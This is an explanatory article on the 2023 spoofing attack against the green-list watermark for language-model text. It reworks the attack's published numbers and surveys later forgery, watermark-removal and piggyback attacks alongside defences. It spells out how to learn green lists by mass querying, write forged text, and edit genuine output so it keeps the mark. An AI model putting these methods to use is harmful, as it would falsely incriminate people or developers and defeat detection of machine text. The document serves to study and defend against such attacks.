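# The 2023 spoofing attack on the green-list text watermark (Sadasivan et al.)

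## How the green-list watermark works and what a detection means

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a language model leaves in its writing and that a detector can find. Readers do not notice it because the model favours certain words only slightly. It is meant to help teachers and platforms recognise machine-written text, and to help investigators trace a harmful passage to the model that wrote it. The most studied design is the green-list watermark, which Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues at the University of Maryland proposed in January 2023 in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*.

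Two months later five researchers at the same university, Sadasivan, Kumar, Balasubramanian, Wang and Feizi, showed how to forge it. Their paper, *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), went online on 17 March 2023, a date that the University of Maryland's *Is AI-Generated Content Actually Detectable?* (2023) confirms. They revised it until 17 January 2025. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it that year, with an added subtitle about stress-testing detectors, as Sadasivan et al., *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?*

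In 2023 text watermarking was still a research matter. Google has since put a watermark called SynthID-Text into its Gemini assistant, as Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that text from every Claude model launched in the EU from 2 August 2026 will be marked. The reason, as Wang and Li (2026) note in *ByteMark*, is that the EU's AI Act now obliges providers to make generated output detectable by machine.

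### How the mark gets into the text

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 or more. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The model then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

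The green-list watermark changes only the draw. In the form with a secret key, each step goes like this:

1. Hash the previous token together with the key. A hash function turns its input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
2. Use that number to start a random number generator, and let the generator split the vocabulary into a green list, holding a share γ of all tokens, and a red list holding the rest.
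3. Add a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
4. Apply softmax and draw the next token as usual.

The previous token alone determines the green list, so the context width h is 1. For example, the green list after "the" is always the same, and it differs from the list after "river". Kirchenbauer and colleagues first describe the scheme without a key, so anybody could run the detector. They then add a private mode in which the company keeps the key and offers detection as a monitored service.

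Setting δ = 2 multiplies the weight of each green token by e², or about 7.4. If γ = 0.25 and all tokens are equally likely before the watermark is applied, the chance of a green token rises from 25% to about 71%. The effect is much smaller when one token is already very likely. If the model gives "Obama" a 99% probability after "Barack" and "Obama" is red, the model still picks it about 93% of the time, even if every alternative is green. The scheme is called a "soft" watermark because it allows red tokens. An earlier "hard" variant in the same paper bans them outright, which would sometimes make "Barack Obama" impossible to write.

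Because the watermark is soft, predictable text carries little of it. One watermarked output in the paper, a near copy of a newspaper's sports report, had slightly fewer green tokens than expected by chance. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a human wrote the text.

### The detection test

The detector does not need the model. It needs the text, the key and the model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. (Wang and Li found that detection degrades sharply with the wrong tokenizer.) With these it rebuilds the green list at every position and counts how many tokens are green. If T is the number of tokens scored, unmarked text should contain about γT green ones, and the z-score measures how far the count lies above that:

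z = (green count − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The denominator is the standard deviation of the count under chance. Detectors usually flag a text when z exceeds 4, which happens by chance about 3 times in 100,000 for a normal distribution.

In their opening example, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had OPT-6.7B, an openly available model, continue a paragraph of their own paper, with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2. The detector found 28 green tokens among the 36 in the watermarked continuation, compared with 9 expected by chance. The standard deviation is √(36 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 2.6, so z = (28 − 9) / 2.6, or about 7.3. They report 7.4 and a probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ of this happening by chance. A continuation without the watermark had a z-score of 0.31.

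The figure of 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ is too small because it comes from the normal curve, which fits badly this far out for a short text. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) recommends the exact binomial probability instead. Here, that is the chance of 28 or more heads in 36 tosses of a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time, which is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. This is several hundred times larger but still negligible, so the verdict doesn't change. The difference matters more near the threshold. A 36-token text needs at least 20 green tokens to pass z = 4, and the exact chance of that is about 9 in 100,000, three times the nominal rate.

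Repetition is a bigger problem, because the formula treats each token as an independent toss but a repeated word pair gets the same colour every time. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", an article that uses the name forty times collects forty green tokens from one toss. Fernandez and colleagues ran the test on 100,000 Wikipedia texts with ten different keys and found false positive rates well above the theoretical ones. One unmarked text, an entry on a genus of insects followed by a long run of line breaks, got a probability of 10⁻²¹ (with h = 2). Under the formula, that is far stronger evidence of a watermark than the 28 green tokens above.

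The fix is to count each combination of context and token only once, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already suggested. With that rule and the exact test, Fernandez and colleagues found that the measured rates matched the theory for every context width above zero. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), a follow-up by the watermark's developers, reported a milder excess, and the same fix worked there. Anyone given a z-score as evidence should therefore find out whether the detector skipped repeats.

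### What the test rejects

If the detector does all this correctly and z comes out at 7, the text contains far more green tokens than would be expected by chance. That alone does not establish that a machine wrote it.

A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if a starting assumption, the null hypothesis, were true. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' null hypothesis is that the text was "generated with no knowledge of the red list rule". A z-score of 7 makes that assumption untenable, so whoever or whatever chose the tokens was following the rule, at least in part. A watermarked model does that, but so does a person using a good enough copy of the lists, and the count of green tokens doesn't show which of them produced the text.

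Kirchenbauer and colleagues go further in the caption to their example, where they say they are "extremely certain that this text is machine generated". This conclusion also assumes that only the model can follow the rule, which the secrecy of the key is supposed to guarantee. The 2023 attack breaks this assumption without changing the arithmetic of the test.

Later papers differ in how they state the hypotheses. Fernandez and colleagues test "the text is natural" against the alternative that a watermarked model generated it, and a forged text fits neither description. In *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) start with a text that has already been flagged. The company that holds the key then needs a second test to decide whether the watermark is genuine or forged.

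The figure of 3 in 100,000 also does not apply to forgeries, because it is the rate among texts whose writers know nothing of the lists. How many flagged texts are forgeries depends on how many people choose to forge them, and the z-test does not limit that number.

Human work can also carry a watermark without any forgery. Anthropic warns that a detector may find one when Claude only proofread, formatted or translated what a person wrote, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). Because the watermark survives light editing, someone can make genuine output offensive by changing a few words, and a detector can still flag it, although the model wrote most of the text but not the offensive words.

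### Spoofing and removal

Spoofing means producing text that the detector wrongly attributes to a model. In a removal attack, a person rewords text the model did write until the detector no longer flags it.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues assume an attacker who wants text without the watermark. They sort attacks into inserting, deleting and substituting tokens, and do not include spoofing. For the hard variant with γ = 0.5, they calculate that an attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 of 1,000 tokens to lower z as much as possible still leaves it at about 6.3.

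The two attacks hurt different people. Removing the watermark mostly hurts readers who mistake machine text for a person's work, such as a teacher grading an essay or a voter reading what looks like a neighbour's letter.

A spoofer can harm a model's developer by publishing abusive text that carries the developer's watermark. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) tested this by training a second model on the watermarked output of Llama 2-Chat, a model with safety training, and having the second model answer harmful requests. The harmful answers had a median length of 593 tokens and a median detection p-value of 0.002. That p-value is suggestive, but it corresponds to a z-score of about 2.9, so the typical answer would not have passed a threshold of 4.

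A spoofer can also harm a private person, who may be accused of using AI if the pattern ends up in writing they submit as their own. Feizi told the University of Maryland that such accusations can do great damage and are often impossible to dispute. Gloaguen and colleagues add that some watermarks encode the customer's identity, so a forger could incriminate a particular user. They also mention that a developer whose model really did write something harmful can use spoofing as an excuse and claim that somebody faked the mark.

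### Measuring a detector's errors

Papers on detecting AI text commonly use three measures. The false positive rate is the share of human texts that the detector flags as AI, and the true positive rate is the share of AI texts that it flags. Both depend on the threshold score for flagging a text. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random AI text scores above a random human text, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 50%.

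Suppose four human texts have z-scores of −0.8, 0.3, 1.1 and 2.0, and four AI texts have z-scores of 1.6, 4.5, 6.2 and 7.3. At a threshold of 4, the detector flags three of the AI texts and no human text, so the true positive rate is 75% and the false positive rate is 0%. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 catches the last AI text but also flags one of the four human texts. The AUROC is the share of AI–human pairs in which the AI text scores higher, which here is 15 of 16, or about 94%.

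If someone removes the watermark from the AI text that scored 4.5 by paraphrasing it until it scores 1.0, the true positive rate at threshold 4 drops to 50%. If instead someone adds a fifth human text, forged to score 5.0, the false positive rate rises from 0% to 20% and the AUROC falls to 85%. In these statistics, a successful spoof is a false positive that someone caused deliberately.

Published error rates usually leave out forged texts. With γ = 0.25, δ = 2 and a detection threshold of 4, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 99.4% of 505 watermarked texts of about 200 tokens, with no false positives among about 500 ordinary human texts. That human sample is too small to confirm a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000, and it contains no forgeries, so it doesn't measure how often the detector flags spoofed text.

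### What the attacker has

The attacker can send prompts to the watermarked model and read its answers, as any customer can, but does not have the key or know how the detector works internally. Sadasivan et al. describe the attack as working "without white-box access to the detection method". The watermark's general design is public because Kirchenbauer and colleagues published it.

An attacker can learn about the lists from the model's answers, because with h = 1 the same preceding token always produces the same lists, and each answer gives a small sample of them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues warned that an attacker could tabulate which tokens follow which and, at h = 1, uncover many of the red lists, at least in part, "with conceivable effort". They were worried about people removing the watermark, but a forger can use the same table.

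## The attack step by step, and its published example rescored

With h = 1, every token in the vocabulary has its own green list, which determines whether each possible next token is green or red. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a complete table would therefore cover 50,000 × 50,000, or 2.5 billion, ordered pairs. Kirchenbauer and colleagues based their estimate of the work needed to uncover every list on the same product. Sadasivan et al. avoided most of that work by ignoring most of the vocabulary. A forger chooses what to write, and so needs to know the colours only of the words that will appear in the forgery.

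### From common words to a proxy green list

The researchers began by picking 181 common words. These make 181 × 181, or 32,761, ordered pairs, about one for every 76,000 in the full table. The list's length is a compromise, because doubling it to 362 words would give the writer more freedom but quadruple the number of pairs to learn. With γ = 0.25, about 45 of the 181 words should be green after any given word, and only some of those will make sense as the next word.

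The researchers attacked OPT-1.3B, a small, openly available language model that Kirchenbauer and colleagues had also used in their experiments. They sent the watermarked model a million queries, with prompts built out of the 181 words. A language model tends to continue in the vocabulary it has been given, so the answers stayed mostly among those words. Ordinary questions would have wasted most of the queries, because an answer about the French Revolution, for example, is full of names and rarer words, and pairs containing a word outside the 181 are useless.

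Next, for each of the 181 words, they counted how often each of the others came directly after it in the model's answers. Even if each answer had contained only one usable pair, a million answers would have supplied about 30 observations per pair on average. The counts vary widely between pairs, though, because "of the" is very common and "the of" almost never occurs.

The attacker used the words that most often followed a given word as that word's proxy green list, an estimate of the real list. The watermark makes green words more frequent, so frequent followers are more likely to be green.

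The last step was to build a writing tool that shows the writer, after each word, which words are probably green next. The writer picks one that fits, or uses another word if none does. A person still composes the text and can give it any meaning the 181 words allow.

None of these steps needs the detector, so an attacker can evade one of the defences that Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommended, which was to watch for people who send the private detector too many slightly different versions of the same text. The company would have to look for odd traffic to the model itself. A million prompts made of the same 181 words would be odd if they all came from one account.

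The forger's list also doesn't need to be very accurate. To reach z = 4 with γ = 0.25, a text of 115 tokens must be about 41% green, one of 200 tokens about 37%, and one of 1,000 tokens about 30%. The required share falls with length because chance is less likely to produce a given excess in a longer text. So if the writer always followed the tool's suggestions, a text of a little over 100 tokens could still be flagged as watermarked even if fewer than half of those suggestions were green.

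### What raw counts get wrong

The attack's weak point is its assumption that words that frequently follow a given word are green. How often one word follows another depends partly on the watermark, but often more on ordinary usage. In the attackers' counts, "first" followed "the" about 25% of the time. The watermark may account for some of that, but "the first" is a common phrase in any English text.

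If a quarter of the unmarked model's probability after a certain word falls on green words, setting δ = 2 multiplies their weight by about 7.4. The total weight becomes 0.75 + 0.25 × 7.4, or about 2.6. Dividing by that total makes each green word about 2.8 times as likely as before and each red word about 0.39 times as likely.

A green word that would normally follow 1% of the time rises to about 2.8%, while a red word that would normally follow 10% of the time falls to about 3.9%. The red word is still more common, so an attacker who ranks followers by frequency would put it above the green one. The ranking is wrong in this way whenever the red word is normally more than 7.4 times as common as the green one, which is true of many pairs of English words.

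Comparing the counts with unmarked text fixes the problem, because the watermark multiplies a green word's normal frequency by 2.8 and a red word's by 0.39, however common the word is. Without that baseline, a word seen 4% of the time could be a green word that normally follows 1.4% of the time or a red one that normally follows 10% of the time. According to MIT Technology Review's *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024), later attackers estimated the rules of five watermarks by prompting the models many times and comparing the answers with normal text.

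For "first" after "the", common sense can largely replace a baseline. Under the same assumptions, a count of 25% means a normal frequency of about 9% if "first" is green and about 65% if it is red. "First" is unlikely to follow two out of three uses of "the", even in text restricted to a few common words, so it is probably green, but most followers are much harder to classify.

The attacker's baseline has to account for the strange prompts, because even without a watermark the answers would have different word frequencies from a newspaper. Ideally the attacker would send the same prompts to the same model without its watermark. Anyone can do that with OPT, but a customer of a company that watermarks all its output would have to use a similar model or ordinary writing instead.

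Rare words are harder to classify, with or without a baseline, which is another reason to stick to common ones. If the preceding word has appeared 1,000 times, a follower with a normal frequency of 1% should appear about 28 times if it is green and about 4 times if it is red, a difference that is easy to detect. For a follower with a normal frequency of 0.1%, the expected counts are about 3 and 0.4, so 1,000 observations are too few to tell green from red.

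### The two published passages

The June 2023 version of the paper printed two spoofed texts with their scores. The 2025 version has only one of them.

The surviving example is readable. Its nine simple, lower-case sentences are about the importance of doing "the first thing" very well, and it reads as if someone with a small vocabulary wrote it in a hurry. The detector counted 42.6% of its tokens as green and gave it a z-score of 4.36, high enough to classify it as watermarked.

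Those two numbers are enough to recover the token counts. If half the vocabulary were green, 42.6% would be below chance and z would be negative, so γ must be smaller. With γ = 0.25, the z formula gives a length of 115 tokens, which fits the printed passage's combined total of 114 words and full stops. The green count is then 49, since 49 / 115 is 42.6%. Chance would give 28.75 green tokens with a standard deviation of 4.64, and (49 − 28.75) / 4.64 is 4.36, as published.

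The passage barely reached the threshold of z = 4, which takes at least 48 green tokens at this length. With two more red words, it would have failed. A threshold of 5 would also have stopped it, with little loss of detection. In tests by Kirchenbauer and colleagues with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, raising the threshold from 4 to 5 lowered the share of watermarked texts detected from 99.4% to 98.8%. But a forger could still pass by writing a longer text, since a little over 150 tokens with the same share of green tokens reaches z = 5.

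The other passage is a meaningless string of words that repeats phrases such as "where is it about you know". It scored 92.5% green and z = 9.86, which implies 37 green tokens out of 40. A passage this short can reach a z-score that high only if nearly all its tokens are green.

Two examples are too few to measure a trade-off, but they are what one would expect from the method. Following the lists almost without exception produces text that scores very high but contains no sentences. To write sentences, the writer has to accept red words, which here lowered the share of green tokens from 92.5% to 42.6%. The published numbers don't show how much of the drop came from the writer ignoring the tool and how much from the tool being wrong.

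### Counting repeated pairs once

The implied lengths also show that the detector counted every token, although Kirchenbauer and colleagues had advised skipping repeated word pairs. That advice matters for the readable passage because it is repetitive. "The first thing" and "you do" each occur five times, and the last sentence repeats the first with "hence" added at the start.

The following recount is based on the printed passage and is not a result from the paper. The passage's 114 words and full stops form 113 adjacent pairs, of which about 32 repeat an earlier pair. Subtracting 32 from the 115 tokens scored leaves 83. On average, 20.75 of those would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of 3.94.

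The colours of the individual words are not published, so the new score depends on how many of the 32 repeats were green:

| Green tokens among the 32 repeats | Green tokens left among 83 | z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | about 18 | about −1 |
| Same share as in the whole passage | about 35 | about 3.7 |
| 12 | 37 | about 4.1 |
| None | 49 | about 7 |

Under the intermediate assumption that repeats are green as often as the rest of the passage, the z-score falls to 3.7 and the detector no longer flags the passage. The z-score stays above 4 only if 12 or fewer of the 32 repeats are green.

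"The first", "first thing", "thing you" and "you do" account for 15 of the 32 repeats, and if all four pairs are green, z cannot be higher than about 3.4. The repeated pairs may well be green more often than average, since a writer using the tool would tend to return to combinations it had suggested, and "first" after "the" is probably green for the reason given above. So the passage is more likely to fail the corrected test than to pass it, but nobody can be sure without the key.

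This is weak evidence that the watermark resists spoofing. The passage has about 83 different pairs, and at the same share of green tokens, about 97 would be enough for z = 4. Another sentence or two without repetition would probably have carried it over the threshold. The nonsense passage still passes. About 17 of its 40 scored pairs are repeats, but only three tokens in the whole text are red, so at least 20 of the remaining 23 pairs are green and z is at least 6.9. The proxy lists clearly contained real information about the key. The recount only casts doubt on whether the one readable example would fool a detector that follows its designers' advice.

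### What an AUROC of 1.3% means

In the paper's headline spoofing result, the detector's AUROC fell from 99.8% to 1.3%. The first number is for telling the watermarked model's texts from ordinary human ones, and the second is for the same task when the human texts are spoofed. At 1.3%, the detector still separates the two groups very well, but in the wrong order. A randomly chosen spoofed text scores higher than a randomly chosen AI text about 98.7% of the time.

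The readable passage does not fit this pattern, because only 42.6% of its tokens are green. In the first version of the paper, about 58% of the tokens in the watermarked model's own output were green. An AI text of the same length (115 tokens) and with that percentage of green tokens would have a z-score of about 8, nearly twice the forgery's. At 42.6% green, the forgery would have to be about three and a half times as long to reach that z-score.

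The AUROC should therefore have stayed near 100% if the spoofed texts in the test had all been like the readable passage and the AI texts had been unedited and of similar length. At least one of these conditions must not have held. The spoofed texts may have been closer to the nonsense passage, which is greener than the model's own writing and would score higher than nearly every AI text of the same length. They may have been much longer than the AI texts, or the AI texts may have been paraphrased first, which lowers their scores.

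An AUROC does not show how many spoofed texts there were, how long or readable they were, or whether anyone had reworded the AI texts, and two printed examples are too few to establish this. The abstract of the 2025 version of *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* describes human studies, perplexity scores (a measure of how predictable a language model finds a text) and benchmark tests of text quality for the paper's paraphrasing attack, but mentions no such measurements for the spoofed texts.

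AUROC is also an odd way to measure spoofing, because a spoofed text only has to pass the detector's threshold, even if it scores lower than AI text. If a hundred spoofed texts all score 5 and a hundred AI texts all score 10, the AUROC is 100% because every AI text outscores every spoofed one, yet a detector with a threshold of 4 flags all the spoofed texts. In this respect, the readable passage demonstrates the danger better than the 1.3% does, since it was flagged despite scoring well below a typical AI text.

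The 1.3% is good evidence that the proxy lists can push scores above those of the AI texts in the test, but it does not measure the chance that a forged letter or essay would pass for the model's work. A more useful number would be the share of readable spoofed texts, of a stated length, that score above 4 when the detector skips repeated pairs, which neither the 1.3% nor the two examples provide.

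## Testing whether another watermark can be forged

*Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) tests a later attack and reports how many readable forgeries a properly run detector flags, which the 2023 paper does not. The forgeries averaged about 450 tokens, GPT-4 graded their quality, and the detector skipped repeats. Against the one-token scheme attacked in 2023, 80% to 96% of the forgeries were both good enough to read and detected as watermarked.

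They call the 2023 text a proof of concept, and found that the method behind it can't be applied to models trained to follow instructions. This is probably because a chat assistant replies to a string of common words instead of continuing it. Their own attack works on chat models and needs no human writer. To test whether another watermark can resist forgery, an evaluator has to ask several separate questions, because a defence against one kind of forgery often gives no protection against another.

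### Can an attacker learn the rule by counting?

The watermark's designers proposed two remedies in January 2023, a wider context and several keys. If the green list depends on the previous three tokens instead of one, 181 common words form 181³, or about 5.9 million, ordered contexts instead of 181. Any of the 181 words can follow each context, so a forger would have to classify about 1.1 billion combinations as green or red. A million observations would cover fewer than one in a thousand of them.

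The designers' June 2023 paper, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, proposed SelfHash, a more secure scheme for watermarks whose rule is meant to stay secret. In SelfHash, a token's colour depends on the token itself and the three before it (h = 4 by the designers' count).

How a scheme combines the context tokens matters as much as how many it uses. The simplest method adds up the tokens' numbers and hashes the sum. Every token in the context then affects the green list, which helps secrecy but makes the watermark fragile, because one edit changes the lists at the next h positions. If somebody replaces a fifth of the tokens at random, 64% of positions keep both their token and their context at h = 1, but only 41% do at h = 3. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore advised against going beyond h = 2 or 3 with this kind of rule.

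SelfHash avoids the problem with a "minimum" rule. Each token has a secret number, and only the candidate token and the token with the lowest number in the window determine whether the candidate is green. Editing one of the other tokens usually doesn't change the result.

The same rule makes forging easier, because the colour depends on just two tokens, the one with the lowest number and the candidate, however many contexts there are. For 181 words that is at most 32,761 pairs, the same number as in the 2023 attack. The forger doesn't know which token has the lowest number, but the ranking never changes, so a few tokens determine the colour far more often than the rest. A token with a lower number than 90% of the others determines the colour in about 73% of the four-token windows it appears in (0.9³, if the other three are random). Jovanović and colleagues' attack exploits this, and removing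 that part reduced its average success against SelfHash from around 80% to below 50%.

The table gives their results when the watermarked model was Llama 2 13B. The three middle columns show the share of forgeries that were readable and passed the detector, for each open model the attacker used to write them. The last column shows how often an ordinary paraphrasing program that was not given the rule removed the mark from long texts. Ranges cover different kinds of prompt.

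| Scheme | Forged with Mistral 7B | Forged with Llama 2 7B | Forged with Gemma 7B | Removed by paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed green list (h = 0) | 80–89% | 85–99% | 88–98% | 7–10% |
| Previous token (h = 1) | 80–96% | 78–90% | 97–99% | 34–38% |
| SelfHash (h = 4, minimum) | 80–97% | 73–82% | 87–97% | 2–3% |
| Sum of three previous tokens (h = 3) | 77–90% | 22–43% | 39–56% | 71–92% |

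SelfHash was hardly safer from forgery than the one-token scheme, although its watermark was much harder to remove. The sum rule made forgery harder for two of the three attacker models, but paraphrasing usually destroys its watermark. A weak rule also makes a watermark easier to remove, because an attacker who has learned the rule can steer away from green tokens. Doing so raised the removal rate for SelfHash from almost nothing to over 80%.

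The attack used 30,000 queries, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's January 2024 prices. It improved little after about 10,000 queries. The attacker had no access to the detector or to unwatermarked output from the target model.

The detector's threshold favoured the attacker because it allowed one false alarm in 1,000, which corresponds to a z-score of about 3.1. With a limit of one in a million (z of about 4.8), forgeries of SelfHash by Mistral 7B still succeeded 64% to 79% of the time, so the usual threshold of 4 would not have stopped most of them.

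The other setting is the watermark's strength, δ. Jovanović and colleagues used δ = 4, which multiplies a green token's weight by about 55, compared with 7.4 at δ = 2. A stronger watermark is easier to detect in short texts but also easier to learn. Gloaguen and colleagues used δ = 2 for narrower contexts, but chose δ = 4 when they repeated the attack at h = 3 "to ensure high spoofing rates". A test at one strength is therefore weak evidence about a watermark deployed at another.

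### Do several keys help?

The designers' other remedy was to keep several secret keys and choose one at random for each answer. The attacker's counts then mix several sets of green lists. The detector has to try every key, and it needs a higher threshold because more tests give more chances of a false positive. With seven keys, the threshold must rise from 4 to about 4.4 to keep the overall false positive rate the same.

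Published tests of this defence have given conflicting results. Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, found that three keys cut the forgery success rate from 91% to 13%, and that more than seven brought it close to zero. Jovanović and colleagues still forged the SelfHash watermark 68% to 73% of the time when it used four keys.

Much of the gap probably comes from how much text the attackers had. Pang and colleagues used 2.2 million tokens, while Jovanović and colleagues collected 30,000 answers of up to 800 tokens each, for a total of up to 24 million. With four keys, that is 7,500 answers per key, not far below the 10,000 at which their attack levelled off against a single key. A company that relies on several keys would have to limit how much text each customer can collect, and to detect customers who spread their queries over several accounts.

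Extra keys also make removal easier. An attacker can ask for the next word of the same text many times, and the effects of the different keys largely cancel out, revealing what the model would have written without a watermark. Pang and colleagues removed the mark this way from 36% of texts when the watermark used three keys, and from over 97% when it used more than seven. They could not find a number of keys that protected well against both forgery and removal, and recommend limiting queries, which hinders both.

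### Can a model learn the mark from examples?

A forger can train a second model on watermarked text instead of working out the rule, as in the Llama 2-Chat experiment from *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (h = 1, δ = 2). The forger's model answered 71% of the harmful test questions, down from 80% before the training, while the target answered none. The training added the watermark, but too weakly for the typical harmful answer to reach z = 4. The watermark was weaker still in 200-token stretches of those answers, with a median p-value of 0.04.

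In the paper's main experiment, a model trained on 640,000 watermarked passages wrote 200-token continuations of news articles, with a median p-value of 8 × 10⁻⁷, or a z-score of about 4.8. With a wider context (h = 2), the median was 0.1, so half the texts gave almost no evidence of a watermark. But the training showed no sign of having reached its limit. In a variant where the forger could also see the watermarked model's probabilities, five times as much training lowered the median at h = 2 from 0.1 to 0.012. A wider context increases the training this kind of forgery needs but doesn't rule it out.

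Later attacks need far fewer examples. *DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) and *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) each used 10,000 samples, and the latter attacks marked versions of OPT and Llama 3. DITTO trains a small open model on the marked text, measures how the training changed its scores, then amplifies that difference and adds it to the scores of an unmarked model. The attacker doesn't need to know which watermark is in use. An and colleagues report that the forgeries fool the detector and that the attacker can strengthen the mark without noticeably reducing quality.

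Huang, Gong and colleagues (2026) got a much less favourable result in *RLSpoofer* when they tested DITTO on another task, rewriting a 500-token text so that it carries the watermark and keeps its meaning. With the smallest of their five attacker models, DITTO succeeded between 0.25% and 11.8% of the time, depending on the watermark. Plain training on 10,000 examples did better, at 6.5% to 42.3%. DITTO's rewrites had drifted far from the originals, and Huang and colleagues count a rewrite as a failure if its meaning changes too much, even if the detector flags it. That test is fair for an attacker who wants to falsely attribute a particular statement to a model, but too strict for one who only needs some offensive text with the watermark in it.

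RLSpoofer needs only 100 pairs of texts, each an unmarked passage and the marked model's paraphrase of it. It trains the attacker's model by reinforcement learning, rewarding rewrites that keep the meaning and resemble the marked versions. Its best-known result is a 62% success rate, for an attacker model with 4 billion parameters against a scheme called PF-Watermark, compared with 6% for a baseline trained on up to 10,000 examples. Success may be lower for other combinations of model and watermark. Because the attack needs so few examples, limiting queries would do little to prevent it.

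The six schemes they tested were the one-token green-list watermark, three related schemes (Unigram, SWEET and EWD), and two that change how the model draws each token without changing the scores (PMark and PF-Watermark). Sampling-based schemes like these last two are designed not to change the model's word frequencies on average over all possible keys. Jovanović and colleagues had suggested that this might protect against theft of the rule. They also noted a weakness, because a real company uses one key or a few, and the frequencies do change for a fixed key. The result for PF-Watermark supports their point about this weakness.

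Google's SynthID-Text, used in the Gemini assistant, is not among those six schemes or the ones that Jovanović, Pang and their colleagues forged. Gloaguen and colleagues class it with the green-list family, while An and colleagues class it as sampling-based. Attackers have forged watermarks from both groups, which is a good reason to test SynthID-Text but doesn't show how well it would resist forgery.

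### How much does a public detector give away?

None of the attacks so far needs the detector, but forgery gets easier if a company lets the public use it. Jovanović and colleagues found that even a detector that answers only yes or no raises their success rate to almost 100%, because the attacker can write five versions of a text and keep one that passes.

If the detector also returns the score, an attacker can forge the watermark without learning the rule. Pang and colleagues had a local model propose several candidates for each token and kept those that raised the score. This took about three queries per token, or 600 for a 200-token text, and succeeded against the one-token scheme 98% of the time.

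Their defence adds random noise to the score. The noise depends on a secret key and on the exact text, so resubmitting a text gives the same result and the attacker can't average the noise away. Forgery by this route fell to 0%, while the detector's accuracy dropped from 98.2% to 97.2%. The noise is less effective against watermark removal. It also doesn't help against an attacker who has learned the rule elsewhere and uses the detector only to check the finished text.

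### Can someone change what genuine output says?

The easiest forgery starts from text that the model wrote. In what Pang and colleagues call piggyback spoofing, the attacker asks the model for a suitable passage, changes a few words, and presents the result as the model's work. This takes one query and no knowledge of the watermark. In their example, a watermarked biography of Alan Turing has a z-score of 5.98. The edits included changing his year of birth from 1912 to 1950 and "British" to "American", and the score remained 5.98.

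This works because replacing a few words lowers the z-score only slightly. At h = 1, replacing a token can change the colour of that token and of the next one. In a 200-token text with γ = 0.25, the standard deviation of the green count is about 6.1, so losing two green tokens lowers z by about 0.33. Replacing three words, if each is a single token, lowers z by at most about 1, so a text that starts at z = 6 still passes easily.

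Pang and colleagues tested this on a larger scale by having GPT-4 change fewer than three words in each watermarked text to make it false or reverse its meaning. About 94% of the edited texts stayed above z = 4. The researchers read 100 of them and found that 92 were fluent and wrong. In another test, they inserted offensive words at random and could typically add 40 to a 200-token text before the detector stopped flagging it.

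A watermark that survives honest users' edits will also survive an attacker's, so extra keys and secret rules don't prevent this attack. Pang and colleagues conclude that a robust watermark should not be treated as proof of authenticity on its own. A company could compare the flagged text with a record of everything its model has written, which *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* discusses as another way to detect AI text. The comparison would show which words had changed, but the company would have to store all its customers' output.

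### Can the company recognise a forgery?

Gloaguen and colleagues devised a test for forgeries made by learning the rule. A forger knows the colours only of combinations that appeared often enough in the collected text, so in a forgery, common combinations should be green more often than rare ones. Genuine watermarked text is generated with the key, so how common a combination is does not affect how often it is green.

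The company doesn't have the forger's data, so the test estimates how common each combination is from a large collection of web text. It then measures the correlation between how common a combination is and whether its token is green. Genuine text can show some correlation too, because the next word in a stock phrase is nearly certain and the watermark has little influence on it. To allow for this, the company has its own model continue the first 25 tokens of the suspicious text, then checks whether the correlations in the two texts differ by more than chance.

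The table shows the share of forgeries this test caught when it wrongly rejected about 1% of genuine texts. "Counting" is the attack by Jovanović and colleagues, and "training" is the one from *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*.

| Forgery | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, h = 1 | 62% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Counting, h = 2 | 16% | 37% | 73% | 91% |
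| Counting, h = 3 | 47% | 85% | 99% | 100% |
| Training, h = 1 | 48% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Training, h = 2 | 57% | 91% | 100% | 100% |

The test works well on texts of 3,000 tokens but is unreliable at 500, which is longer than many letters and student answers. The longer texts in the experiment consisted of joined passages of 50 to 400 tokens. A company could similarly join posts from one account, but only if it knew that they had the same author. A single forged paragraph like the readable one from 2023, at about 115 tokens, is far too short for the test.

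The test also needs the key, so a person accused because of a watermark can't run it without the company's help. It detects only signs that a forger learned the watermark imperfectly. It should miss most piggyback forgeries, since nearly all their tokens are genuine, and it can't detect text written with a leaked key. Gloaguen and colleagues expect that forgers who choose their queries to fill gaps in their knowledge might avoid leaving such signs.

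A digital signature protects against forgery much more reliably. The company uses a private key to compute a code from the exact text, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the private key, nobody can produce a valid signature for a new or altered text. But as Pang and colleagues point out, a single edit invalidates the signature, so changing a comma is enough to hide that a model wrote the text. Some newer watermarks build a signature into the choice of words, and these too are generally easier to remove.

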